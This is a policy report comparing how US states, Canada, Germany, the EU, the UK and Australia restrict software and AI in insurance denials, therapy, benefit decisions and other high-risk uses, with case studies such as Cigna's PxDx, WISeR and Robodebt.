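In October 2026, Utah signed further contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other organisations (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). One of the new pilots goes beyond renewals and lets an AI issue first prescriptions for acne, but a doctor must review every case (KLIF, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026). The new pilots also have outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). The evidence should therefore depend less on a company's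 own physicians than it did in Doctronic's first five months.

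## US state laws that reserve insurance denials and therapy for clinicians

Doctronic's AI in Utah may recommend renewing a prescription, but it must refer doubtful cases to a physician. Several US states have laws that apply a similar rule to health insurance. Software may approve a treatment, but only a licensed clinician may refuse it on medical grounds. The risk criterion is whether the decision approves or refuses treatment. California's law has been in force since January 2025.

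The laws on insurance denials mainly affect prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks an insurer to agree to pay before treating a patient. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites a survey of 93 insurers, published in 2025. Of those selling individual major medical cover, 68% were using or exploring AI to approve these requests.

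### California's rule

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) prohibits software from acting to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician who is competent in the subject must make that decision, after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. For example, if a doctor asks an insurer to pay for 12 sessions of physiotherapy, software can compare the request with the insurer's guidelines and approve it, but it can't refuse the sessions or cut them to six on those grounds.

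The text is slightly unclear about whether software can issue approvals. One sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, which could include approvals. But that sentence refers to an older provision that covers only denials and modifications, so the more natural reading is that software can issue approvals.

The distinction makes sense because a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. A denial also overrides the judgement of the doctor who asked for the treatment. Insurers have a financial reason to deny, and the rule makes denials slower and more expensive. Doctors have the opposite interest because they earn money from approved treatment, and the California Medical Association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024) confirms that the state's doctors sponsored the bill.

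The rule's weakness is that approvals can also harm patients. An unnecessary spinal operation can cause injury, and software that approves one too easily removes a check that might have prevented it.

SB 1120 also makes a clinician answerable for each denial, and the insurer must give the patient's doctor that clinician's name and direct telephone number. The insurer normally has five business days to decide once it has the information it needs, or at most 72 hours if waiting would seriously threaten the patient's health. The state can fine insurers that break these rules.

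### Similar laws in other states

By August 2025, six states (Arizona, California, Indiana, Maryland, Nebraska and North Dakota) required a clinician to review a claim before an insurer could reject it, according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025). The American Medical Association also lists Texas among the states that passed laws on insurers' use of AI that year. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) counts seven more laws, including those of Alabama and Colorado. Georgia, Utah and Washington also acted in 2026.

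The laws differ in how much they ask of the clinician:

| State | Main requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California | Only a clinician may deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds | In force January 2025 |
| Nebraska | A clinician must make the final review before a rejection | Passed June 2025 |
| Washington | Only a clinician may deny on medical grounds, and AI can't be the sole basis | In force June 2026 |
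| Alabama | AI can't be the sole decision-maker, and insurers must disclose its use | In force October 2026 |
| Georgia | AI may take part in decisions, but a clinician must review and approve a denial | In force January 2027 |

The details for Georgia come from Holland & Knight (2026), and those for Washington from PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. A ban on AI as the "sole" decision-maker is the weakest kind of restriction, because an insurer might comply by having someone click "confirm". California and Washington also specify what the clinician must consider.

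State laws don't apply to many insured Americans. Federal law generally keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work. States also have little power over Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. But since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on individual circumstances and have clinicians review denials, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). RISE considers those rules the template for the state laws.

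### When a clinician only signs

A clinician's signature proves little if the clinician hasn't read the file. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system used by Cigna, a large US insurer. The software flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna didn't accept for the diagnosis listed, and Cigna's doctors signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

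Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as simple sorting software that doesn't use AI and helps the company pay routine claims faster. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. But a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

SB 1120 would still cover such a system despite Cigna's two points, because the law applies to any "algorithm, or other software tool" and includes reviews after treatment. A clinician couldn't consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum review time and doesn't require insurers to record whether the reviewer opened the file, so a regulator might not find out that the history wasn't considered. Patients sued Cigna over PxDx, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case continue.

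The dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict is about how much the software influenced the people deciding on coverage. The tool compares a patient with earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients' families alleged that UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for care against doctors' advice. The health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the estimate, which would mean that employees who disagreed with the software risked missing a target.

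UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict helps plan care but doesn't make coverage decisions, and that its medical staff base those decisions on Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed, partly because the insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions. Neither this ruling nor the one on Cigna settled whether the insurer had broken the law.

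The families also alleged an error rate of 90%, based on how often UnitedHealth's denials were reversed on appeal. That figure is a poor estimate of the tool's accuracy because, by the families' own account, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than average. With so few appeals, an insurer can't rely on them to reveal its mistakes.

### Medicare's WISeR model

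Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required prior authorisation before 2026. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies use AI to help review the prior authorisation requests.

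A doctor can treat the patient without asking first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every denial. At a July 2025 public session on the trial, CMS officials gave no further detail about how thorough that review had to be, according to Reed Smith.

The payment scheme is more controversial. Medicare reimburses its usual claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, as GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains. WISeR companies instead receive a share of the spending they prevent, so they earn money only when they deny a request.

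CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* includes several safeguards. A company loses its payment if the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal, and it must pay for reviewing every resubmission. It can earn only one payment per patient for each service. CMS also audits decisions and pays less to companies with low scores for accuracy and speed.

A company that would earn $100 for denying an injection would still get at least $90 if its quality scores were low. Low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that obtained CMS records through a lawsuit. Losing the whole payment when a doctor successfully challenges a denial is a stronger deterrent, but it depends on doctors challenging wrong denials. If they successfully challenge 60 out of 100 wrong denials, the company keeps its payment for the other 40. CMS could weaken the incentive to deny care by paying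 the same fee for every correct decision, approval or denial.

### WISeR's results so far

Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that in the first six months, patients in the six pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country, using electronic health records from before and after the launch.

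The trial probably caused the drop. Levin-Scherz (2026) points out in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that services CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change. He adds that the records weren't limited to Medicare patients, so the effect on those patients may have been larger. But the researchers couldn't tell from the fall in use whether the treatments patients didn't receive were wasteful or necessary.

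Figures for Texas suggest that human review changes many decisions. The company there initially approved 62% of requests, and human review raised that to 84%, according to Healthcare Dive. Reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that hadn't passed at first. The nationwide approval rate in Medicare Advantage was 92%, counting partial approvals, but WISeR concentrates on services that CMS thinks doctors overuse, so a lower rate doesn't prove that denials were wrongful.

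Some denials are harder to defend. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (KFF Health News, 2026) reports that a radiologist in Oklahoma said he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, and the reviewer still refused the operation because of numbness. A doctor in Arizona requested a neck injection and got a denial about the mid-back. Doctors suspect AI errors, although the head of Oklahoma's vendor, Humata Health, said he hadn't heard of any hallucinations. If these accounts are accurate, the clinician required to review each denial either made the error or failed to catch it.

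Delays have been a more common complaint. CMS tells companies to answer within 72 hours, but EFF found a request that had waited 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* reports that in February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. A rule that restricts only denials would not prevent these delays, and a patient in pain who gets no answer is little better off than one who gets a refusal. California's law handles delays better because it bars software from delaying care and sets deadlines.

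Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that it would approve every request until the software was ready. This was a sensible fallback under a rule that restricts denials but not approvals, because it might cost Medicare money but wouldn't delay treatment.

WISeR's future is uncertain. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the trial to Congress before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the trial. According to Hanson, temporary government funding runs out on 11 December, and opponents could use the next spending bill to stop the trial.

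### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning AI therapy. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. A company can't offer therapy to people in Illinois unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

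Therapists may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing. They may also use it to draft treatment plans, provided they review and approve them, and to help with notes on recorded sessions if the client consents in writing. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

The best argument for the ban is that in therapy the conversation is the treatment. A therapist could approve a plan before a client sees it, but couldn't approve each of a chatbot's replies without making the conversation unbearably slow. Some replies have been dangerous. In a 2025 study, researchers from Stanford and other universities told a commercial counselling chatbot that they had just lost their job and asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres, and it gave them the height of the Brooklyn Bridge.

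One argument against the ban is that many people can't find or afford a therapist, and some chatbots may help them. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested one called Therabot on 210 adults in a randomised trial, also published in 2025. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51%, much more than in the comparison group. But that group was on a waiting list and received no treatment, and staff monitored the chatbot's messages. The trial therefore doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist or would be safe without monitoring.

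The Act also leaves out much of what people use, because general-purpose chatbots can discuss someone's depression as long as nobody offers them as therapy. The maker of Ash, an app designed for emotional support, blocked users in Illinois and complained that the law did not restrict these less specialised chatbots. Banning only the specialised products could make users less safe. Illinois could reduce that risk by letting a product apply for an exemption based on a clinical trial, which the Act does not allow.

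### Evidence of accuracy and federal challenges

The insurance laws require little evidence that the software is accurate. SB 1120 requires insurers to review their tools periodically "to maximize accuracy and reliability" and lets state officials inspect them, but it sets no maximum error rate and requires no independent test before use. Maryland's insurers must report every quarter whether they used AI in denials, which doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. WISeR measures accuracy, but a poor score costs a company little.

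In a better test, independent clinicians would decide a random sample of cases, including approved ones, without seeing the software's recommendation. Regulators could then compare error rates between insurers and see whether each insurer's own clinicians were correcting mistakes. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, also call for more transparency about how AI tools approve or deny claims.

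Federal efforts to override state AI laws have so far had little effect on these rules. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, and the Commerce Department to evaluate such laws by 11 March 2026. By mid-2026, Commerce hadn't published its evaluation, and the Justice Department had acted only in Colorado, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

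The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so an insurer in California still has to comply with SB 1120. Congress could override the state laws, but under a 1945 federal statute, a federal law overrides state insurance regulation only if it specifically concerns insurance. Illinois's ban on AI therapy doesn't regulate insurance, so a general federal law on AI could override it more easily.

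## Government decisions about individuals: Canada, Germany and the right to human involvement

Government departments, like health insurers, use software in decisions that can deny people something they need, such as a benefit, permit or visa. Canada scores the likely effects of each system to decide how much a person must be involved. In Germany, the test is whether an official would have had any discretion in the decision. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions made without human involvement, and US federal agencies must follow a list of minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. All four rules are binding, although the Canadian and US ones are government instructions to departments rather than statutes.

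### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets rules for Canada's civil service, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, but not to the tax agency. It covers any software that makes or helps make a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. That includes simple rules-based programs, unless they only do a calculation or apply a criterion that the law spells out, such as a minimum age of 18.

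The directive can apply even when an officer makes every final decision. Veterans Affairs Canada uses AI to summarise medical and service records in disability claims, and its employees then decide the claims. This is partial automation under the guide's criteria, because a summary can influence the officer who reads it.

The latest version of the directive dates from June 2025, and departments had until 24 June 2026 to make existing systems comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a study of AI risk management in Canada. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when it starts to design a system, and again before launch, when it publishes the result. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's level. The requirements in the table come from the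 Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation text for the current version.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision | Outside experts | Who approves the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Slight, brief and easily reversible | Software | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software | At least one | Assistant deputy minister |
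| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and possibly ongoing | A person | At least one | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and permanent | A person | At least two | Treasury Board |

At levels I and II, staff help with quality checks and can override the software, but nobody has to look at a decision before it takes effect. At levels III and IV, a person must review the software's recommendation for accuracy and approve the decision before it takes effect.

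Every department must publish a plain explanation of how its system works. From level II upwards, the department must also give anyone it refuses a benefit or service the reasons for that decision, including the main factors and how officers used the software's output.

The outside experts check the department's answers to the questionnaire, its data, and whether the system treats people fairly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) calls for reviewers with about five years of relevant experience. The department must publish the review, or a summary, before launch. This evidence standard is stronger than those in Singapore's framework and the FSB's guidance, because outsiders examine the system and the public can read the findings. But the department chooses the reviewers and can reject their recommendations if it gives a reason,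 and there is no minimum accuracy requirement.

The directive describes its levels by how serious, reversible and lasting the effects are, but on the questionnaire a system can score up to 55 points for the kind of data it uses and only 52 for its impact.

A department can also lower a system's level by taking precautions. If it earns at least 80% of the 77 points for measures such as consultations and audit trails, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score. A system with 90 risk points would fall from 53% to 45%, which would move it from level III to level II, where no person has to make the final decision. An audit trail counts toward this reduction even though it doesn't make a refused visa easier to reverse.

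The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the correct one. A department that doesn't know whether its system harms disabled applicants therefore gets a better score than one that knows it does. The highest-scoring answer would be a safer default.

### Scoring a benefit system

When an employer sends new information about someone's earnings, an officer may have to recalculate an old claim for employment insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. There are about 300,000 of these recalculations a year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a machine-learning model to predict whether each one would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that it could close the cases predicted to stay the same and send the rest to officers.

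Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* list the points for every answer:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Without the system, the service would be late or inefficient | 2 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| The system supports an officer | 2 |
| The effects are reversible and brief | 2 |
| There is little or no impact on rights, equality, health, finances or the environment (1 point each) | 5 |
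| The system uses personal information to make decisions about the same people | 6 |
| It draws on several data sources and connects to other systems | 8 |
| Data security, control and collection | 4 |
| Total | 30 |

The department completed an older version of the questionnaire, which put the system at level I. On the current scale, 30 points out of 169 would be 18%, which is also level I. Software could therefore close a claim without a person's approval or any outside review of the system.

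Employment and Social Development Canada had assessed a nearly identical model before. In that assessment, the department answered that the system replaced a human decision and that the programme was under intense public scrutiny. The model scored only 27 points but was placed in level II, which requires an outside expert, because the department used an even older questionnaire. A system's level can thus depend on how a department describes it and which year's form the department fills in.

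The assessments also leave the model's accuracy unclear, and the score doesn't account for this. The department estimated that about 10% of recalculations change the benefit and that the model identifies unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. If this means that 90% of the claims it labels "no change" are unchanged, the model is useless, because closing every claim unread would be right about as often. The figure might instead mean that the model finds 90% of the unchanged claims, which would be more useful. An outside expert would probably have asked which meaning was intended.

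A claimant whose increase the model missed would lose C$300 in the median case and C$900 on average. The department rated this as "little to no impact" and relied on random spot checks and claimants' questions about their files to find mistakes. The rating seems reasonable for one person, but if the department closed 100,000 claims and wrongly denied 5% of the claimants an average of C$900, those 5,000 people would lose C$4.5 million in total.

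### Germany's test of discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets software issue an official decision by itself only if another law permits this for that type of decision and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

Discretion means that an authority may choose what to do once the facts are settled. For example, a city that "may" allow a street festival can refuse one that meets every formal requirement. A margin of judgement concerns whether a legal standard has been met. German courts give examiners this margin when they mark an essay, because two competent examiners could reasonably disagree. Section 35a rules out full automation in both cases. Online vehicle registration involves neither, because an owner who supplies the right documents is entitled to the registration, and German law allows software to complete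 it by itself.

Judgement matters much less in Canada. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an AI assistant for staff who handle civil servants' pay. The department acknowledged that the assistant makes assessments requiring judgement or discretion, which added 4 points to a total of 54. The assistant stayed in level II, where the directive lets software make the final decision, but the department chose to leave every decision to its staff.

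The two criteria can therefore lead to opposite results. Canada would let software decide whether to accept a late application for a C$100 grant, even if that takes judgement, because little is at stake, but Germany wouldn't. Germany does let software issue income tax assessments of any size under a separate provision of its tax code, unless something about the case calls for an official.

Germany's test is easier to apply in advance, because a lawyer can usually tell from the statute whether it leaves the official a choice. The test also gives the legislature a say before automation starts. But the test in Section 35a doesn't require anyone to show that the software gets rule-bound decisions right.

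Section 35a also restricts only full automation, so it has the same loophole as the US insurance laws that ban AI only as the "sole" decision-maker.

Germany's section 35a restricts AI agents more than it appears to, because it requires an official for cases that involve weighing an unusual set of facts. Those are the cases for which a department would mainly want a language model, since fixed automation already handles decisions that leave no choice.

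### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article applies to companies as well as governments, and covers decisions such as refusing a loan or cancelling a benefit.

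The law firm Freshfields lists three exceptions to Article 22: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain its own suitable safeguards. Governments mostly rely on such laws, so Article 22 restricts them less than it first appears to.

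The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole in the rule, and the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that the bank, not the agency, had made the decision.

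The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither organisation would have owed her an explanation, because SCHUFA claimed it made no decision and the bank didn't know the reasons for the score. The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. A welfare office whose staff almost always follow a fraud score may be in the same position as the bank. Whether a decision draws strongly on a score is a question of fact, and the Court gave no percentage.

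Regulators have since tried to define what counts as meaningful human involvement. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch authority expects assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm left out. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, asks in a checklist for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter checks elsewhere (EDPS, 2026). Both documents are guidance. Mike (2026), in an article on Article 22 and SCHUFA, argues that explanations of how a system reached its output are legally necessary for people to contest it, but aren't enough without genuine human oversight.

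In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to specify when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right to avoid them. The EU AI Act lists credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits as high-risk uses.

### The UK's relaxation

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been able to make significant decisions about people by software alone, provided they tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and give them human intervention if they ask. Chambers and Partners expects this to make automated decisions much easier for employers.

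The old restriction still applies to sensitive data, such as health records. A company can now reject a job application automatically without meeting one of the three exceptions, but if it bases the rejection on the applicant's medical history, it still needs an exception and usually a public-interest ground as well.

The change is smaller for welfare. British social security law has let computers decide benefit claims since 1998, so these decisions already fell under the exception for decisions authorised by law. The stricter rule still applies to many disability claims because they rely on health records.

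The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has long advised that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to overrule the software, and must weigh its recommendation instead of routinely applying it. The ICO's *Human review* also suggests that organisations log each review, including any override and the reviewer's reasons, and test the process on a sample of decisions. In a draft impact assessment for new guidance, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

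The UK Act's safeguards shift work onto the person affected, because an official has to review a refusal only if someone complains. Prior approval has an official review every refusal. Few people might complain under the Act, just as few appeal insurance denials in the US.

### US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which uses a risk criterion close to SCHUFA's. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, with or without human oversight. OMB presumes that AI used to decide eligibility for important federal benefits is high-impact.

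Agencies had until April 2026 to apply seven minimum practices to these uses, or stop using the AI:

- Test the system before deployment in conditions close to real use.
- Write an assessment of its purpose, data, benefits and risks.
- Monitor it for worsening performance and harm.
- Train the people who operate it.
- Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- Offer people a timely human review or appeal.
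- Seek feedback from users and the public.

These practices don't include prior approval, so an agency could let AI refuse a benefit and rely on appeals. Canada would forbid this at level III.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Waivers make sense in an emergency, but M-25-21 also makes the officer who grants them responsible for promoting AI in the agency. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt. OMB's December 2025 memorandum on buying language models, M-26-04, added requirements about accuracy and political neutrality without replacing these practices.

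### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt shows how these criteria might apply to a real failure. From 2015, Australia's welfare department tried to find people it had overpaid by comparing the earnings they had reported each fortnight with their annual income on tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

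Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job and claimed unemployment benefit from January to June. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She then appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefit, although she reported everything correctly. Averaging avoids this error only for people with a steady income all year, which people on unemployment benefit rarely have.

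Officers had previously investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year, often by checking with employers. At its peak, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

The department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging wasn't a lawful basis for a debt. The government stopped relying on it alone in November 2019, shortly before conceding a test case in the Federal Court. The court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money. In 2020 it agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to a further A$475 million.

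#### Would the four rules have stopped it?

Canada's directive would probably have covered Robodebt, because the law didn't prescribe averaging, though a department that saw the calculation as simple arithmetic might have disagreed. Level III, where a person must make the final decision, starts at about 86 points. Even with the maximum 52 points for impact, Robodebt would have needed another 34, and officials who believed they were recovering genuine debts wouldn't have scored its impact that high. At Level II, which is more likely, an outside expert would still have had to examine the method before launch, and might well have noticed the flaw in dividing by 26. The directive also requires departments to consult their lawyers, but the Australian department had done that and still gone ahead.

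Section 35a wouldn't have applied directly, because Germany has a separate rule for automated social benefits. It would also have been a poor safeguard. It would have allowed the department to automate the debt calculations, because Australian law already let it use computers for these decisions and working out a debt from someone's earnings involves no discretion. An official would have had to decide on waivers, because the department had discretion to waive debts in special circumstances. But the main problem was that the earnings were wrong, which a test of discretion doesn't detect. Germany's general duty on authorities to investigate the facts would have been a better safeguard.

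Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a Robodebt notice would clearly have had a legal effect. The government would have argued that a law authorised the automation, and the dispute would have been about whether the safeguards were suitable. At best, each person would have had a right to human review. The UK's version of Article 22 gives much the same right. Robodebt's victims could already ask for a review, and hundreds of thousands of them still paid. The GDPR's separate requirement that personal data be accurate might have helped them more than Article 22.

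M-25-21 wouldn't have applied, because OMB's definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people. This is a serious gap in any law that covers only AI. If M-25-21 had applied, its most useful practice would have been testing before launch. The department could have taken 500 old cases for which it already had the payslips, run the averaging and counted the false debts. This test would have taken a day and shown that the method failed for anyone with irregular earnings.

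Adding officials would not have been enough by itself. Staff were more involved in later versions of the scheme, but they still raised debts by averaging because that was the method they had been given. Human approval can catch a mistake in one case, but a clerk who must use the same faulty formula as the software will reach the same wrong answer.

### Australia's response

A royal commission reported on Robodebt in July 2023 and made 57 recommendations. One was to consider a general law on automated government decisions, with clear explanations for the public and a body to monitor and audit the systems. The government accepted this recommendation, and the Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper in November 2024. The paper places no duties on departments.

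Parliament has passed narrower measures. A 2024 law created a new tribunal for appeals against government decisions and brought back the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that can look for problems across the system. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act also require organisations to say in their privacy policies when computer programs use personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people. Disclosure would have helped journalists and lawyers find Robodebt sooner, but it wouldn't have required the department to test the program.

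### Agents that work across services

Governments have started to build agents that act for citizens. In September 2025, Ukraine launched Diia.AI, an assistant that can issue an income certificate within a chat. In January 2026, the UK government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for its main website, starting with support for jobseekers. The UK's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, tells departments to keep "meaningful human control at the right stages", but it is guidance and lets them decide which stages those are.

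The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* (2026) points civil servants to guidance on working with AI agents. It lists this guidance under generative AI, separately from the directive on automated decisions. The directive may still apply to agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on the legal infrastructure for AI, notes that the directive's definition of an automated system could extend to an agent that delegates or transacts.

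Rules about single decisions are hard to apply to an agent that works across departments. Suppose a man tells a government AI agent that he has lost his job and moved house. The agent changes his address with three departments, ends his childcare subsidy and applies for employment insurance. Ending the subsidy is plainly a decision under the Canadian directive, but checking that a form is complete before passing it on is not, because the guide treats this as clerical work. Yet if the agent wrongly marks his insurance form incomplete and never sends it, he could miss the deadline even though no one has refused his claim.

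SCHUFA's reasoning suits this problem better than Canada's or Germany's criterion, because the Court looked at which step determined the outcome. If an agent reports to the insurance office that the man resigned, when his employer dismissed him, and the officer relies on that report to refuse the claim, the report may itself count as the automated decision. Whoever runs the agent would then have to explain it, even if the officer in another department signed the refusal.

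## The EU AI Act: restriction by listed use

How strictly the EU AI Act restricts an AI system depends mainly on whether the system's purpose is on a list. The list includes software that scores people for loans but not software that pays a company's bills, regardless of how independently either acts. The Act is binding and entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for "high-risk" systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

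### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before it goes on sale, such as diagnostic software in class IIa or above under the EU's medical device rules. It can also have a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which names specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

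High-risk systems are legal, but their providers (usually the companies that develop them) have extra duties. *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists continuous risk management, data quality and technical documentation among these duties. For most listed high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, and the Act sets no maximum error rate.

A system's purpose is whatever its provider says it is for in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement doesn't affect whether a purpose is on the list. A bank therefore can't take its credit-scoring system off the list by having an employee approve each score. This avoids the loophole in the US insurance laws that restrict AI only when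 it is the "sole" decision-maker.

### Five entries on the list

The examples in the right-hand column follow the Commission's draft.

| Area | High-risk use | Examples outside the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Evaluating a person's creditworthiness or producing a credit score | Detecting financial fraud, assessing companies |
| Life and health insurance | Assessing a person's risk or setting the price of cover | Handling claims, car and home insurance |
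| Public benefits | Evaluating eligibility, or granting, reducing, withdrawing or reclaiming a benefit | Choosing which office handles an application |
| Emergency services | Classifying emergency calls, dispatching or prioritising responders, triage | Transcribing calls, general disaster forecasts |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating or electricity | Forecasting energy demand, cybersecurity |

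The credit entry covers a credit agency's scoring system even if another company uses the score to decide on the loan. SCHUFA's argument that the bank made the decision would not keep its scoring system out of this entry.

The insurance entry classes a system that sets an applicant's premium as high-risk, but not one that decides whether a health insurance claim is valid or how much to pay. US states have been most concerned about these claim decisions. The omission is hard to justify, because a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation may lose far more than an applicant who is quoted a slightly higher premium. A patient denied payment may still have a right to human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR.

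The benefits entry includes reclaiming money, so it would cover an AI system that looked for overpayments. The entry probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt, which followed a fixed formula, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs. Flagging a claim for possible fraud is high-risk even if an official then investigates, because the flag alone can delay a payment.

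Similarly, software that listens to waiting emergency calls and alerts staff to life-threatening ones is high-risk. It does not dispatch anyone, but if it misses a heart attack, the caller stays in the queue.

The infrastructure entry covers only AI that directly protects people or property from physical harm, and only when it is used by an operator that its government has formally identified as critical. The Commission excludes a system that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid, although it accepts that the system's errors could affect the grid's stability. It treats detecting anomalies in grid data as high-risk when this supports decisions on matters such as shutdowns, but not when it "enriches" the decisions of an operator who checks the anomalies. These examples are hard to reconcile because a grid company could reasonably describe the same software either way.

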